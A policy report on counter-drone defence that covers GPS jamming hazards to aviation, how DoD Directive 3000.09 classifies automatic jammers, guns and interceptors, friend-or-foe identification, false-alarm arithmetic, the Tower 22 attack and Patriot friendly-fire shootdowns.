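Navigation jamming can reach much farther than the drone it is meant to stop. On May 14, 2026, a medical plane hit a mountain near Ruidoso, New Mexico, killing all four people aboard. The Air Force was jamming GPS about 100 miles away, and the FAA had warned of effects up to 400 miles away, according to The Daily Wire. The jamming came from a military exercise, not a counter-drone system.

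The pilots of a medical plane reported GPS problems, as did the pilots of three other aircraft, according to ABC News' *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed* (2026). An air traffic controller got the military to stop jamming. Controllers let the jamming resume after the medical plane's pilots said they could see the airport, and the plane crashed shortly afterwards. Investigators have not determined the cause, and a retired airline pilot told ABC News that losing GPS should not by itself bring down an aircraft.

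The military stopped jamming quickly because the controller knew who was doing it and how to reach them. Pilots had also received a warning before the exercise. A base that jams a drone ten seconds after detecting it can't warn pilots in advance, and an automatic jammer might start before anyone at the base has called air traffic control.

Spoofing can be worse for pilots than jamming, because a receiver that loses its signal usually shows a fault, while a spoofed receiver may show a false position without warning. The Army has placed powerful jammers around White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico to drown out the signals from its own spoofing tests before they can mislead civilian aircraft, according to the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (2026).

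It is hard to tell how often counter-drone equipment disrupts navigation. FlightSafety reports that an FAA guide from March 2026 lists military testing and training as the most common US causes of interference, but also includes police action against drones. GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026) found that the FAA couldn't monitor all spectrum-related threats in real time, so it may miss some incidents. Britain's aviation regulator has reported a "dramatic increase" in jamming by the military and police, driven mainly by the growth in drones, according to sUAS News' *Civil Aviation Authority issues guidance as counter-drone technology disrupts UK airspace* (2026).

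### Emergency radios, friendly drones and falling drones

Manufacturers' claims about interference have become more cautious as their jammers have become more powerful. BlueHalo's *TITAN C-UAS* (2022) said Titan made drones land "without disrupting nearby communications or electronics". That version transmitted 36 to 65 watts, depending on the band, and had a range of up to 1.5 km. Titan 4 transmits more than 550 watts, presumably across all its bands, and has twice the range. AV promises only to minimize disruption to friendly communications, and warns on the data sheet that the government has not fully tested Titan for compatibility with other radio systems and that it "may pose an interference hazard". People are safe from the antenna's radiation if they stay at least three feet away, so the main risk is to other people's radios.

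Some of those could be emergency radios, because one of Titan's bands, at 868 MHz, is close to frequencies that many US police and fire departments use. The choice is harder when a pilot controls the drone over the cellular network, because a crew that blocks the network could also block 911 calls.

The U.S. Army calls jamming one's own side "frequency fratricide" and tells leaders to check for it before they use a jammer. Friendly drones are especially vulnerable because they may use the same frequencies as hostile ones. If a crew jams those frequencies while an interceptor drone is in flight, the operator may lose the link needed to call off its attack. Automatic jamming could therefore remove human control over a weapon that can destroy an aircraft.

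A jammed drone may crash, and even a gentle landing can leave explosives on the ground, so the Army has units call a bomb disposal team once the drone shows no control link. If the units suspect explosives, they must mark the spot so the team can see it from 50 to 100 meters away.

### Permission to transmit

The false alarms near Reagan National show that approval to use a frequency protects other users only if operators stay within its terms. Nobody checks each transmission from an automatic jammer beforehand, so its software must enforce the limits on frequency and power, and someone must update those limits when the approval changes.

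The Pentagon is trying to speed up these approvals, partly through Hegseth's September 2026 memorandum. *U.S. Agencies Coordinate Counter-Drone Testing and Deployment* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a November agreement among five federal departments provides for FAA reviews to limit disruption to aircraft and their navigation equipment. Such a review could determine which frequencies are safe to use near a particular airport, but it would not prevent a crew from using the wrong ones.

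### Drones that don't need a radio link

These methods stop only drones that depend on the signals they attack.

| How the drone is guided | Control-link jamming | Satellite jamming or spoofing | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot with a radio link | Often works | May cause drift | Works if the system can imitate the link |
| Stored route using satellites | Little effect | Often works | Usually no link to take over |
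| Pilot on the cellular network | Requires blocking the network | May cause drift | Difficult |
| Pilot with a fiber-optic cable | No effect | Little effect if the pilot can steer by camera | No radio link to take over |
| Onboard camera and software | No effect | Little effect | No link needed |

A fiber-guided drone also evades sensors that detect radio control signals, so a system like Titan, which relies on radio detection, might never start jamming it, even in automatic mode.

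Drones can also combine methods. According to the Army, a pilot can disconnect the link, let the drone fly a stored route and reconnect near the target. Some drones fall back on motion sensors if they lose satellite navigation. If a drone flying at 30 meters per second loses GPS 3 km from a base, and its position error grows by one meter per second, it arrives about 100 meters off course. That error might save a parked aircraft, but the drone would probably still hit the base.

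Ross told CTC Sentinel that attacking the control link works very well against commercial drones but less well against modified ones. The task force now wants weapons that attack what every drone needs to fly, such as its rotors. Ross traces the need for physical weapons against small drones to the 2025 exercise in Florida.

This shift makes it harder to decide whether to engage, because the crew has to choose a weapon whose effects it can't reverse, often after jamming has failed. If the crew tries to jam a fiber-guided drone for 15 seconds, the drone comes 450 meters closer and a 90-second window shrinks to 75 seconds.

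A base could save time by letting software start jamming as soon as it is tracking a drone, while an operator prepares to fire. The operator could hold fire if the drone turned back. A continued approach would not prove that the drone was hostile, because a civilian survey drone on a stored route might also keep flying despite the jamming.

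## How the directive sorts each kind of counter-drone weapon

Bases rely on different clauses of Directive 3000.09 to let software jam drones and to let it shoot at them. The directive includes a flow chart for deciding whether a weapon needs senior review, which means approval by three top Pentagon officials. The chart's result is clear for some counter-drone weapons and doubtful for others.

The classifications below follow the January 2023 text, which was still the latest public version on December 6, 2026, three months after the White House deadline for an update. They are unofficial, because the Pentagon rarely discusses how it classifies particular weapons. In 2019, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed senior review. Either no program had met the criteria, or any that did had received a waiver. By 2023, officials were declining to name weapons that had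 gone through the review, according to DefenseScoop (2023). In June 2026, DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still described the department as "largely unforthcoming" on the subject.

### What an exemption means

An exempt weapon skips senior review but must still pass the Pentagon's ordinary approval process. A commander can still tell the crew to keep the automatic mode off, so an exemption alone does not permit them to fire automatically.

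Exemptions differ from waivers, which let a weapon skip a review it would otherwise need. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory, the fiscal 2026 defense act requires the defense secretary to notify Congress within 30 days of issuing a waiver and to include the reasons, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. The rule covers only waivers, so an exempt automatic gun can enter service without this notice.

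### The flow chart and the seven results

The chart in the Department of Defense directive sorts weapons by whether an earlier senior review already covers them or they fit one of the four exemptions in paragraph 1.2.d: (1) semi-autonomous weapons, (2) supervised defense of staffed bases and crewed platforms, (3) supervised defense of uncrewed vehicles and vessels, and (4) non-lethal, non-kinetic force. The chart abbreviates these exemptions, leaving out the words "local defense", the condition that an uncrewed vessel must be operationally deployed, and the reference to the Pentagon's policy on non-lethal weapons. The results below follow the full wording in paragraph 1.2.d.

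| Case | Clause | Result | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. C-RAM gun in automatic mode on a staffed base under attack | 1.2.d.(2) | Exempt | Can an operator stop it in time? |
| 2. Interceptor sent at a track an operator chose | 1.2.d.(1) | Exempt | Does it also have an autonomous mode? |
| 3. Same interceptor told to attack any drone in a zone | 1.2.d.(2) | Exempt only under certain conditions | How far away may the zone be? |
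| 4. Automatic jammer | 1.2.d.(4) | Probably exempt | Does the non-lethal policy cover jamming? |
| 5. Automatic microwave weapon | 1.2.d.(2) or (4) | Exempt if supervised and defending a staffed base against a swarm; otherwise doubtful | Are its effects reversible? |
| 6. Automatic gun defending an uncrewed vessel | 1.2.d.(3) | Exempt if supervised | What counts as defending? |
| 7. Automatic gun facing one surveillance drone at a US base in peacetime | None | Needs senior review for this use | Is surveillance an attack? |

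A service that is unsure whether a weapon needs senior review can ask the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, which includes officials from the Pentagon's policy, legal, purchasing and testing offices.

### Guns and interceptors at a staffed base

A C-RAM gun in automatic mode selects its own targets, so it isn't semi-autonomous. It qualifies for the second exemption if an operator is supervising it, because mortar rounds and drones are materiel, people live and work on the base it defends, and the attack leaves little time to respond. The same gun guarding an ammunition store with nobody on site would not qualify, since the exemption covers only installations with personnel.

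The directive's exclusion of unguided munitions could apply to the C-RAM's shells, but extending it to the whole gun would make little sense because the gun's computer selects the target.

An interceptor is semi-autonomous if a crew sends it at one chosen track, even if it steers itself at the end of its flight. But if the Army also plans to let it attack any drone in a zone, it has an autonomous mode and must qualify under another clause of the directive or go to senior review.

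A laser-guided rocket such as APKWS may be outside the directive, which excludes munitions that an operator guides manually and gives laser-guided ones as an example. That exclusion fits when a person holds the laser on the drone, but not when software chooses the target and aims the laser.

In the third case, "any drone" is a general class of target, and limiting it to one zone doesn't make it a specific target group. The interceptor is therefore autonomous and needs the exemption for supervised base defense.

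Whether it gets that exemption depends on the zone and the attack. If 30 Shahed-type drones are approaching and the zone ends 3 km from the fence, the interceptor probably qualifies. If the zone is 40 km away, "local defense" is harder to argue. At 63 meters per second, a Shahed would take more than ten minutes to fly from there to the base, enough time for one operator to approve about 60 targets at ten seconds each.

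Supervising interceptors is also a problem because it depends on a radio link. Breaking Defense read the 2023 text as letting a remote weapon keep firing when the network fails and no supervisor is on site, but a weapon that nobody can stop hardly counts as operator-supervised. An interceptor that aborts its attack when it loses its link would fit the definition better, though an attacker could then defeat it with a jammer.

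### Jammers and takeover tools

An automatic jammer probably qualifies for the fourth exemption, for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel. This exemption does not require supervision, because it covers "autonomous weapon systems", while the two before it cover only "operator-supervised" ones. A jammer could therefore run with nobody at the controls and still be exempt.

The doubt comes from the policy the exemption refers to, the Department of Defense's *DoD Executive Agent for Non-Lethal Weapons (NLW), and NLW Policy* (2013), usually cited as Directive 3000.03E. It defines non-lethal weapons as those explicitly designed and primarily used to incapacitate people or materiel immediately while minimizing deaths, permanent injury and undesired damage to property. The policy does not apply to certain electronic warfare capabilities, including jamming, deception and intrusion, even though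 a jammer seems to fit the definition.

The exemption therefore requires a jammer to comply with a policy that appears not to cover jammers. On a strict reading, only weapons that the policy covers can qualify, so an unsupervised jammer would need senior review. On a looser reading, the jammer qualifies because it can't violate a policy that doesn't apply to it. The looser reading seems better, because the flow chart's questions cover only the kind of force and target, and the directive's 2012 version exempted, for example, some forms of electronic attack. If the Pentagon took the strict view, a supervised jammer defending a staffed base against a swarm could still use the second exemption.

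Directive 3000.09 does not apply to "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". A cyber takeover tool that counts as a cyberspace capability therefore does not have to meet even the requirements that the directive places on an exempt jammer, although other Pentagon policies and the law may restrict it.

The directive doesn't define "cyberspace capability". A tool that sends false commands by radio could count as either a cyberspace capability or electronic warfare. If a system jams a drone after failing to take it over, the jamming part should still fall under the directive.

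### Microwave weapons and the test of reversible effects

Under Department of Defense policy, non-lethal weapons should have reversible effects, meaning the target can recover and work as it did before. The usual measure of reversibility is the time and effort recovery takes.

On this measure, a microwave weapon that brings down flying drones hardly seems non-lethal. A drone with a burned-out motor controller needs at least a new part, and even one that would otherwise need only a restart will probably break when it falls.

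There are also arguments for calling a microwave weapon non-lethal. The policy contrasts non-lethal weapons with those that destroy mainly through blast, penetration and fragmentation, and microwaves do none of these. Developers are supposed to minimize *undesired* damage under the policy, but bringing down the drone is what the crew wants. The policy doesn't mention microwave weapons, so its text doesn't settle whether they count as non-lethal.

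At a staffed base, an automatic microwave weapon may not need the non-lethal exemption, because with a supervisor it can use the second exemption against a swarm, the attack it was built for. Without a supervisor, it would depend on the non-lethal exemption, which would be hard to defend if the beam could disable a crewed helicopter's electronics. The policy requires developers to study a non-lethal weapon's full range of effects on people before anyone uses it in operations.

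### Uncrewed vessels and a lone surveillance drone

An automatic gun on an uncrewed vessel is exempt only while it is defending the vessel, and the directive doesn't specify what counts as defending. In enemy territory, almost any weapon could count as defending the machine that carries it. Zachary Kallenborn, then a policy fellow at George Mason University, gave Breaking Defense the example of a robot dog that carries supplies and an automatic cannon. If it wandered near enemy tanks, it could fight them without senior approval, even though tanks usually have people inside.

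A gun that shoots at drones diving on its own vessel is an easier case. But if the drone is heading for a crewed ship nearby, the gun is defending that ship, so the second exemption applies instead, and it covers only time-critical or saturation attacks. The gun's software may not be able to determine which vessel the drone will hit.

Of the seven cases, only the automatic gun facing one surveillance drone at a US base fits no exemption. One drone does not saturate a defense, and the crew has time to decide while it circles and films. The drone also might not be attacking. Commanders at US bases may treat unauthorized surveillance as a threat, which gives them grounds to act against the drone, but that doesn't make its flight an "attack" under the directive.

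The gun itself may still be exempt if the Pentagon bought it to stop mass attacks, but paragraph 2.12.c bars combatant commanders from letting their forces use it outside the exemptions without senior approval. Such use at a US base seems to need senior approval too, because the directive binds every part of the Pentagon, including a service that plans the use. A lawyer might argue that the paragraph doesn't apply to a US base commander, who often acts under standing rules or federal law and not under a combatant command, but this argument seems weak.

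The crew can avoid the problem by having an operator select the drone. A very literal reading might put even that outside the exemptions, because the clause on semi-autonomous weapons excludes any gun that also has an autonomous mode. But the drafters can hardly have intended that result, since it would make it harder for a crew to use the gun with more human control.

### The unclear terms

One workable test for a **time-critical** attack would be whether the defenders have less time than an operator needs to approve every shot individually. With 90 seconds available and ten seconds per decision, an operator could approve shots at nine drones, so an attack would become time-critical at ten. The Pentagon has not adopted this test, and a commander could instead argue that any drone diving at a barracks is time-critical.

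If a similar test defined a **saturation** attack as one the operators can't keep up with, a base with fewer operators could, oddly, use automatic fire sooner. Ten drones would saturate a base with one operator, but it would take 28 to saturate a base with three. Long incursions are also hard to classify. Vincent reports that some of the drone swarms over sensitive US sites flew for extended periods. Fifty drones that hover for an hour are numerous, but they give the defenders plenty of time and may not be attacking.

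The directive gives no distance for **local defense**, and its clause on networked defense makes "local" harder to interpret. The word could refer only to the place the weapon protects, however far away the weapon is, or it could also limit how far out the weapon may attack.

The directive leaves unclear how the membership of a specific target group can change. If six selected drones split up, the software may still have a continuous track on each, so it can identify the ones the operator chose. If it loses the tracks for 30 seconds and then detects six drones of the same model, it can't determine whether they are the same ones. Continuous tracking would be a sensible condition, but the directive doesn't include it.

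The hardest requirement to apply to a gun is that a supervisor be able to stop an engagement before unacceptable levels of damage occur. Even at the Phalanx's slower rate of fire, a 100-round burst ends in two seconds, probably before a supervisor can react. The supervisor can prevent a second burst, but the first may already have hit a helicopter.

Supervision works better before the gun fires. If the gun selects a drone 3 km away and opens fire at 1.5 km, the supervisor has 50 seconds to reject a target flying at 30 meters per second. The requirement is therefore realistic for a gun that displays its target and waits before firing, but much less so for one that selects a target and fires at once. The directive doesn't require the gun to wait.

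The directive also does not give a figure for unacceptable collateral damage. Its definition of an unintended engagement bases that limit on the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent, so the limit may differ from one operation to the next.

### Two proposals for the definitions

Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS want the revised directive to cover targeting software as well as the weapons it controls. They argue that the Pentagon still looks for autonomy in the drone or missile, while the decision to strike is moving into the software that merges sensor data and assigns targets. They would define an autonomous weapon system as any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether that agent is inside a munition or is software that commands one.

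Suppose a counter-drone gun fires only at tracks it receives from command software, and the software sends them without human approval. Neither the gun nor an operator selects the targets, so the gun alone fits neither the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon nor that of a semi-autonomous one. If the software counts as part of the weapon, the two together are clearly autonomous. But whether it counts is arguable, because the directive leaves the definition of "weapon system" to a Pentagon dictionary and excludes systems that are not weapons.

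However, the proposal is very broad. Bondar and Mande would include any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction, which might cover a program that only ranks tracks for an operator. If every substantial change to such a program required a new senior review, bases might have to wait longer for updates that help their crews. That delay could work against Bondar and Mande's goal of having the military begin experimenting with more autonomy now.

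The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defense bill would have the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told the magazine this would be a "big change".

Noah Tan argues in Just Security that the Pentagon should keep the directive's categories but explain how they apply to current weapons, especially how tightly a specific target group must be bounded. In Tan's example of the scattered tank formation, it is also unclear whether the commander who approved the attack is responsible for unlawful strikes. Tan wants the update to address AI agents that plan and carry out several steps, and weapons that work as parts of a larger network. Clearer categories would also help buyers, because Tan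 notes that contractors describe their products in whatever terms win contracts.

A modest update would also carry less risk than a hurried rewrite. In a June 2026 letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth, Senator Gallego warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian harm, DefenseScoop reported. He added that the United States could lose access to bases or airspace abroad after such an incident, which would give adversaries a reason to trick hastily fielded weapons into causing one.

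Tan's clarifications would help most with zones and with swarms that split up. Bondar and Mande's definition would matter most where command software assigns the targets. Neither proposal defines "time-critical" or "local defense", or resolves whether the non-lethal exemption covers jammers.

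## Telling hostile drones from friendly and civilian ones

Whichever clause of Directive 3000.09 covers a weapon, the person or program that selects the target has to work out whose drone it is. Defenders have to infer whether an aircraft is hostile, because no sensor measures that directly. They use the signals the aircraft sends, the flights they already know about, and what radar, radio receivers and cameras pick up. Most of this evidence is better at showing that an aircraft is friendly or civilian than that it is hostile.

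### Military IFF

In identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio on the ground sends a coded signal toward a tracked aircraft, and a transponder on the aircraft sends back a coded reply. The current US version, Mode 5, encrypts the exchange and can also broadcast without being prompted. The US Army has contracted for a new transponder, the APX-128, that uses such broadcasts to send an aircraft's position and speed to other friendly aircraft.

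A valid Mode 5 reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, because an enemy would need the current encryption keys to fake one. Earlier codes did not stay secret. In the Second World War, the Germans recovered enough Allied transponders to crack the code and track Allied aircraft by their own replies, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Is That Our “DOT”?*

A missing reply is much weaker evidence than a valid one, because the transponder may be broken, switched off or loaded with expired keys, or the aircraft may not have one. IFF can positively identify only friends, as the trade magazine Military Embedded Systems points out.

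Many small friendly drones have no transponder. For years, the smallest transponder certified for Mode 5 weighed seven pounds, more than a third of a Group 1 drone's maximum weight. The Pentagon saw little need for a smaller one because its small drones flew only short distances and stayed near friendly forces. Then Navy crews had trouble telling their own Puma drones from Iranian Ababils over the Persian Gulf. In Iraq and Syria, homemade Islamic State drones looked just like US Ravens until it was too late to engage them, Inside Unmanned Systems reports.

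Manufacturers have since solved much of the weight problem. Shephard Media's *DoD approves miniature IFF transponder* describes a certified model that uses 3.5 watts and weighs 53 grams, which would add less than 4% to the weight of a 1.5-kilogram quadcopter. But Mode 5 also needs an encryption module, and Defense Advancement's *Identification Friend or Foe & Mode 5 Combat ID for Military UAS* presents a similar transponder as suited to Group 2 drones and larger. Someone also has to load and protect encryption keys on every drone, which is awkward for cheap drones that crews expect to lose.

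### ADS-B and Remote ID

Most crewed aircraft in busy US airspace broadcast ADS-B, a radio message sent about once a second that gives the aircraft's identity, position, altitude and speed. Anyone with a cheap receiver can read it. It is often the quickest way for a counter-drone crew to recognize an airliner or a medical helicopter.

ADS-B messages are neither encrypted nor authenticated, so an attacker could broadcast a false one. Radar can expose some fakes. If a message describes an airliner flying at 130 meters per second and radar shows a small object moving at 30, the message is wrong. Missing broadcasts are a more common problem. Some light aircraft don't need ADS-B if they stay away from busy airspace, and some military crews have flown with it switched off. The FAA generally bars small drones from transmitting it because thousands of them could crowd the frequency, so it is normal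 for a small, slow radar track to have no ADS-B signal.

Drones have a separate system, Remote ID, which works roughly like a license plate. The FAA requires most drones over 250 grams (0.55 pounds) to broadcast an identification number and their position, altitude and speed. They must also broadcast the location of the pilot's controller or the takeoff point, which helps police find a hobbyist whose drone has strayed over a base.

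A Remote ID signal proves only that a transmitter is sending a message in the right format. An attacker can disable it or copy another drone's number, and a drone that broadcasts correctly may still be filming the base. US military drones don't have to use Remote ID, and in combat broadcasting would reveal where the pilot is. A quadcopter that isn't broadcasting could therefore belong to an attacker, a hobbyist with an old model or the base.

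Remote ID messages have a short range because drones send them by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. If a receiver first picks up a drone's message at 1 km, a drone flying at 30 meters per second arrives about 33 seconds later. Many control links use the same radio band as Remote ID, so a crew that jams the band to stop one drone may also lose the Remote ID messages of every other drone nearby.

### Flight plans, corridors and shared positions

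A base can recognize an aircraft that transmits nothing if it knows when and where to expect it. Pilots can file flight plans, and the base can reserve a corridor for its own drones, such as one 200 meters wide that is open for two minutes at 6 a.m. The crew then treats a track in the corridor during those two minutes as probably friendly.

A friendly drone can be delayed and reach the base after its scheduled corridor has closed. A quadcopter flying at 15 meters per second covers the last 6 km in 400 seconds, but a headwind of 5 meters per second lengthens that to 600 seconds, making it more than three minutes late. An attacker who has watched the base can also fly a hostile drone in behind a returning friendly one.

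A more direct method is for each friendly drone's control station to send the drone's position to the base's command software, which matches it to a radar track. The match can never be exact. If the position is five seconds old and the drone flies at 15 meters per second, it may have moved 75 meters. With a radar error of 50 meters, the software has to accept any track within 125 meters of the reported position as a possible match. If a hostile drone is inside that circle and the radar has missed the friendly one, the software could label the hostile drone friendly.

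Position sharing also tends to fail during an attack, when the crew needs it most. The crew's own jammers may cut the friendly drones' data links or corrupt their satellite navigation. A base could keep the last confirmed label on each drone for as long as the radar follows it without a break.

### What radar, radio and cameras reveal

Sensors can classify an object that doesn't transmit its identity. Radar measures its size, speed and movement, and a good radar can also detect the flicker of spinning rotors, which distinguishes a drone from a bird. A radio receiver may identify a particular model by its control signal. Cameras usually confirm what another sensor has already found, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *JIATF-401 Issues Counter-Drone Sensor Guide Emphasizing Privacy Protections*.

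All of this identifies the type of drone, but not its owner or what the owner wants. A classifier that recognizes a popular commercial quadcopter with 99% accuracy would produce the same result whether the drone belonged to a wedding photographer, a spy or a soldier. A camera may show markings or a package under the drone, but not what is in the package.

The Pentagon's counter-drone handbook therefore advises defenders to consider four things together: the person flying the drone, the platform, how that person controls it, and the payload. Assessing all four can take much longer than an engagement lasts. In December 2023, unidentified drones flew over Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia on and off for 17 days. Inside Unmanned Systems reports that the base had to move its F-22 fighters before officials could determine what was flying, who was flying it or why.

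### Why an accurate classifier can still be mostly wrong

Even a good classifier raises mostly false alarms if hostile drones are rare. The following figures are illustrative and don't describe any real system.

Suppose a base tracks 1,000 objects, of which 10 are hostile. Its classifier catches 98% of the hostile ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest:

*hostile tracks flagged = 10 × 0.98 = 9.8*

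*harmless tracks flagged = 990 × 0.02 = 19.8*

The classifier flags about 30 tracks, but only about 10 are hostile. If the base let a gun fire at every flagged track, the gun would also shoot at about 20 birds, friendly drones and civilian aircraft.

A second check helps a great deal if it is independent, meaning that it is no more likely to misclassify the tracks the first check got wrong than other tracks. The table assumes that both checks have the same error rates.

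| Rule | Hostile tracks flagged | Harmless tracks flagged | Share of flagged tracks that are hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 9.8 | 19.8 | 33% |
| Two independent checks, and both must flag the track | 9.6 | 0.4 | 96% |
| Two independent checks, and one flag is enough | almost 10 | 39.2 | 20% |
| Both must flag the track, but half of the first check's false alarms also fool the second | 9.6 | 10.1 | 49% |

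The last row is probably closer to what happens when a base adds a camera to a radar. If the friendly drones are the same model as the hostile ones, both sensors correctly identify the model and both raise a false alarm. A better second check uses a different kind of evidence, such as the shared positions of friendly drones. If those positions and civilian broadcasts identified 80% of the harmless tracks, the false alarms would fall from about 20 to four, and 71% of the flagged tracks would be hostile. This assumes that no attacker sends a false identity.

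Requiring two checks doubles the share of hostile drones the base misses, from 2% to 4%. The base could limit the harm by requiring two flags to fire but only one to turn a camera toward the track or order people to take cover.

The result also depends heavily on how common attacks are. If 500 of the 1,000 tracks were hostile, 98% of the flagged tracks would be hostile after a single check. If only one were hostile, about 5% would be. The same automatic mode could therefore be fairly safe during a mass attack but dangerous on an ordinary night. A commander who doesn't know what normally flies near the base can make little use of a manufacturer's accuracy figure.

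Brigadier General Ross of the counter-drone task force has warned that it is easy to "confuse a sense of vulnerability with a sense of threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Counter-UAS task force turns to Intelligence Community for input on real-world threat*). He has asked US intelligence agencies for authoritative assessments of the threats at home and abroad, which could help commanders estimate how many of their tracks are likely to be hostile.

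### Tower 22

Failing to recognize a hostile drone is also an identification error, and it can be deadly. On January 28, 2024, an attack drone hit the living quarters at Tower 22, a US outpost in Jordan near the Syrian and Iraqi borders, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 70 people.

The first explanation for the drone attack that killed US troops in Jordan was mistaken identity. A day after the attack, *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024) described preliminary reports that the drone may have been taken for a US drone returning to base. The New York Times' *Mix-Up preceded deadly drone strike in Jordan, U.S. officials say* cited two unnamed officials who gave a similar account and said the confusion was why the air defenses did not respond at once.

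About a week later, The Intercept (2024) reported a different explanation, citing a preliminary military finding that the base had never detected the drone. A Washington Post report carried by Republika said this was probably because the drone flew too low.

The Army's full investigation supports neither account completely. According to a Washington Post article on the findings, published in Stars and Stripes (2025), the crew in the operations center was watching a US drone finish its flight at 5:30. A minute later, an unknown object appeared on the radar screen, approaching from the south. The crew kept watching the US drone as it came in to land, and the base's surveillance camera stayed pointed at it. Nobody assessed the unknown object or ordered people to take cover.

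The radar detected something, but the investigators did not conclude that the crew had labelled it friendly. Crew members said they had seen only two objects, which they took for birds or considered too far away to matter. The US drone contributed mainly by distracting the crew, and the attackers may have timed their attack to coincide with its landing. The Army withheld more than half of the report's 4,500 pages, so the public account may be missing important details.

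The crew at Tower 22 could not have shot the drone down anyway. The base had only electronic defenses, because Army Central, the Army's headquarters for the Middle East, had denied its request for a suitable air defense system four months earlier. Jamming might not have stopped a drone that was following a stored route. But the crew could have ordered everyone into the bunkers. They had about four minutes to do so, far longer than the 90 seconds in the earlier quadcopter example, and very few tracks to assess.

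The crew therefore struggled more with attention than with speed. Its members were exhausted from 12-hour shifts and unsure of their roles. An enlisted leader, not an officer, was in charge, and the crew "did not feel fully empowered to make important decisions", according to the investigation. The radars also did not classify objects as drones. The Army has since shortened the night shift to eight hours, added leaders and increased training.

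Automation could have helped without any authority to fire. If software had sounded an alarm for any approaching track that nobody had assessed within 30 seconds, people would have had three and a half minutes to take cover, though birds would also have caused some false alarms. An automatic gun, which the base did not have, is a less convincing remedy. If it had been set to fire at any unidentified drone heading for the base, it might have stopped the attack, but it might also have shot down the US drone that was landing.

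### Attempts to share identities and tracks

The Navy is sponsoring the Micro IFF, a small transponder that R-Cubed Engineering developed to confirm the identity of friendly small drones and vehicles (Navy STP, 2026). There appear to be no public test results showing how often a base gets a correct reply from small drones that carry such a transponder.

A transponder helps only if the defenders can read it, and US agencies don't always share even basic information about their flights. Funk and Toropin (2026) report that on February 26, 2026, the military used a laser to shoot down a Customs and Border Protection drone near Fort Hancock, Texas. The agency had not told the military that it was flying there, according to DroneXL (2026). A phone call or a shared map could have prevented the mistake without new equipment on the drone.

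Three months earlier, at a November 2025 meeting of about 50 agencies, Ross had called for "a common air picture that includes drones" (Lopez, 2025, *Dozens of federal agencies initiate counter-UAS collaboration*). One obstacle is that some tracks come from secret radars and others from unclassified sensors, and ordinary networks can't combine them. Another is the amount of traffic. Over the previous year, US forces had reported about 3,000 drone incursions across the southern border and more than 60,000 drones just south of it. Ross said they were "not there yet", and the task force planned to look at how agencies in the Washington area pass tracks to the people who can act on them.

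The Army has made some technical progress. At Project Flytrap 4.5, an exercise in Europe in November 2025, it tested a common data format that lets radars, cameras and acoustic sensors from different countries feed one display without custom programming. The tests included a connection to FAAD C2. An officer quoted in *Army enhances C-UAS data flow and interoperability during Project Flytrap 4.5* (Edwards, 2026) said the format had matured enough to make integration possible. The article doesn't report how many tracks the combined system identified correctly. Better connections can also spread errors, because a wrong label from one sensor appears on everyone's screen.

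The next exercise, Flytrap 5.0, showed how hard it is to follow friendly and hostile drones together. In Lithuania in the spring of 2026, about 150 US soldiers fought a mock battle against a company of British paratroopers, with both sides flying small drones. At times tens of drones were in the air, but probably never a hundred. *FlyTrap 5.0* (Wright, 2026) quotes Lieutenant Colonel Jason Kruck, the US squadron commander, as saying the air picture "definitely got crowded" and reports him saying that it could quickly become overwhelming, even with a plan and control measures in place. He said the picture cleared up as the troops worked on integrating the systems. The Army was still analyzing the data in mid-May and gave no figures for correct or mistaken identifications.

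Troops at US bases still do some of the record-keeping by hand. Cory Siskind, head of the company Base Operations, told DefenseScoop that troops on recent deployments logged drone sightings in a spreadsheet and turned them into a daily slide for their commander. She said that before her company began working with the Air Force's Air Mobility Command, the command sent its detections to another agency and waited two months for an analysis that was out of date when it arrived. Siskind is selling a replacement, but the details are specific enough to be credible.

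Her company's software compares flights across bases and looks for patterns, such as a drone that keeps returning along the same route. Vincent (2026) reports in *AFWERX moves to operationalize counter-drone analytics prototype as unauthorized incursions surge* that Air Mobility Command wants to know whether each drone's pilot is "careless, clueless, or criminal". In late 2026, the Air Force expanded the contract by up to $2 million to turn the prototype into a working tool by early 2028. From a history of past flights, a crew could learn that an approaching drone had visited three other bases that month and filmed each one. The history would be less useful against a drone on its first flight, and attack drones normally fly only once.

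## Friendly-fire shootdowns by US air defenses

Since 2003, US air defense missiles have shot down at least three friendly aircraft with people aboard. Patriot missiles hit a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 during the invasion of Iraq, killing three people, and a Navy cruiser shot down another F/A-18 over the Red Sea in 2024. Like crews operating counter-drone weapons, these crews had to decide quickly whose aircraft they were tracking, though none of the missiles was designed mainly for small drones. The inquiries into the shootdowns are detailed enough to distinguish the software's errors from the crews'.

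### The Patriot's two firing modes

The Patriot is the Army's main long-range defense against aircraft and ballistic missiles. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s, describes its two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only when an operator authorizes it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon as Directive 3000.09 defines the term. The operator can abort a missile in flight in either mode.

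Engineers adapted the Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there are many more friendly aircraft to confuse with a threat. When the Army fielded the Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use the automatic mode. Crews switched the mode on in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraq's Scud missiles left too little time for a person to take part in each step. There were anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, but Hawley says the Army came home trusting the mode too much.

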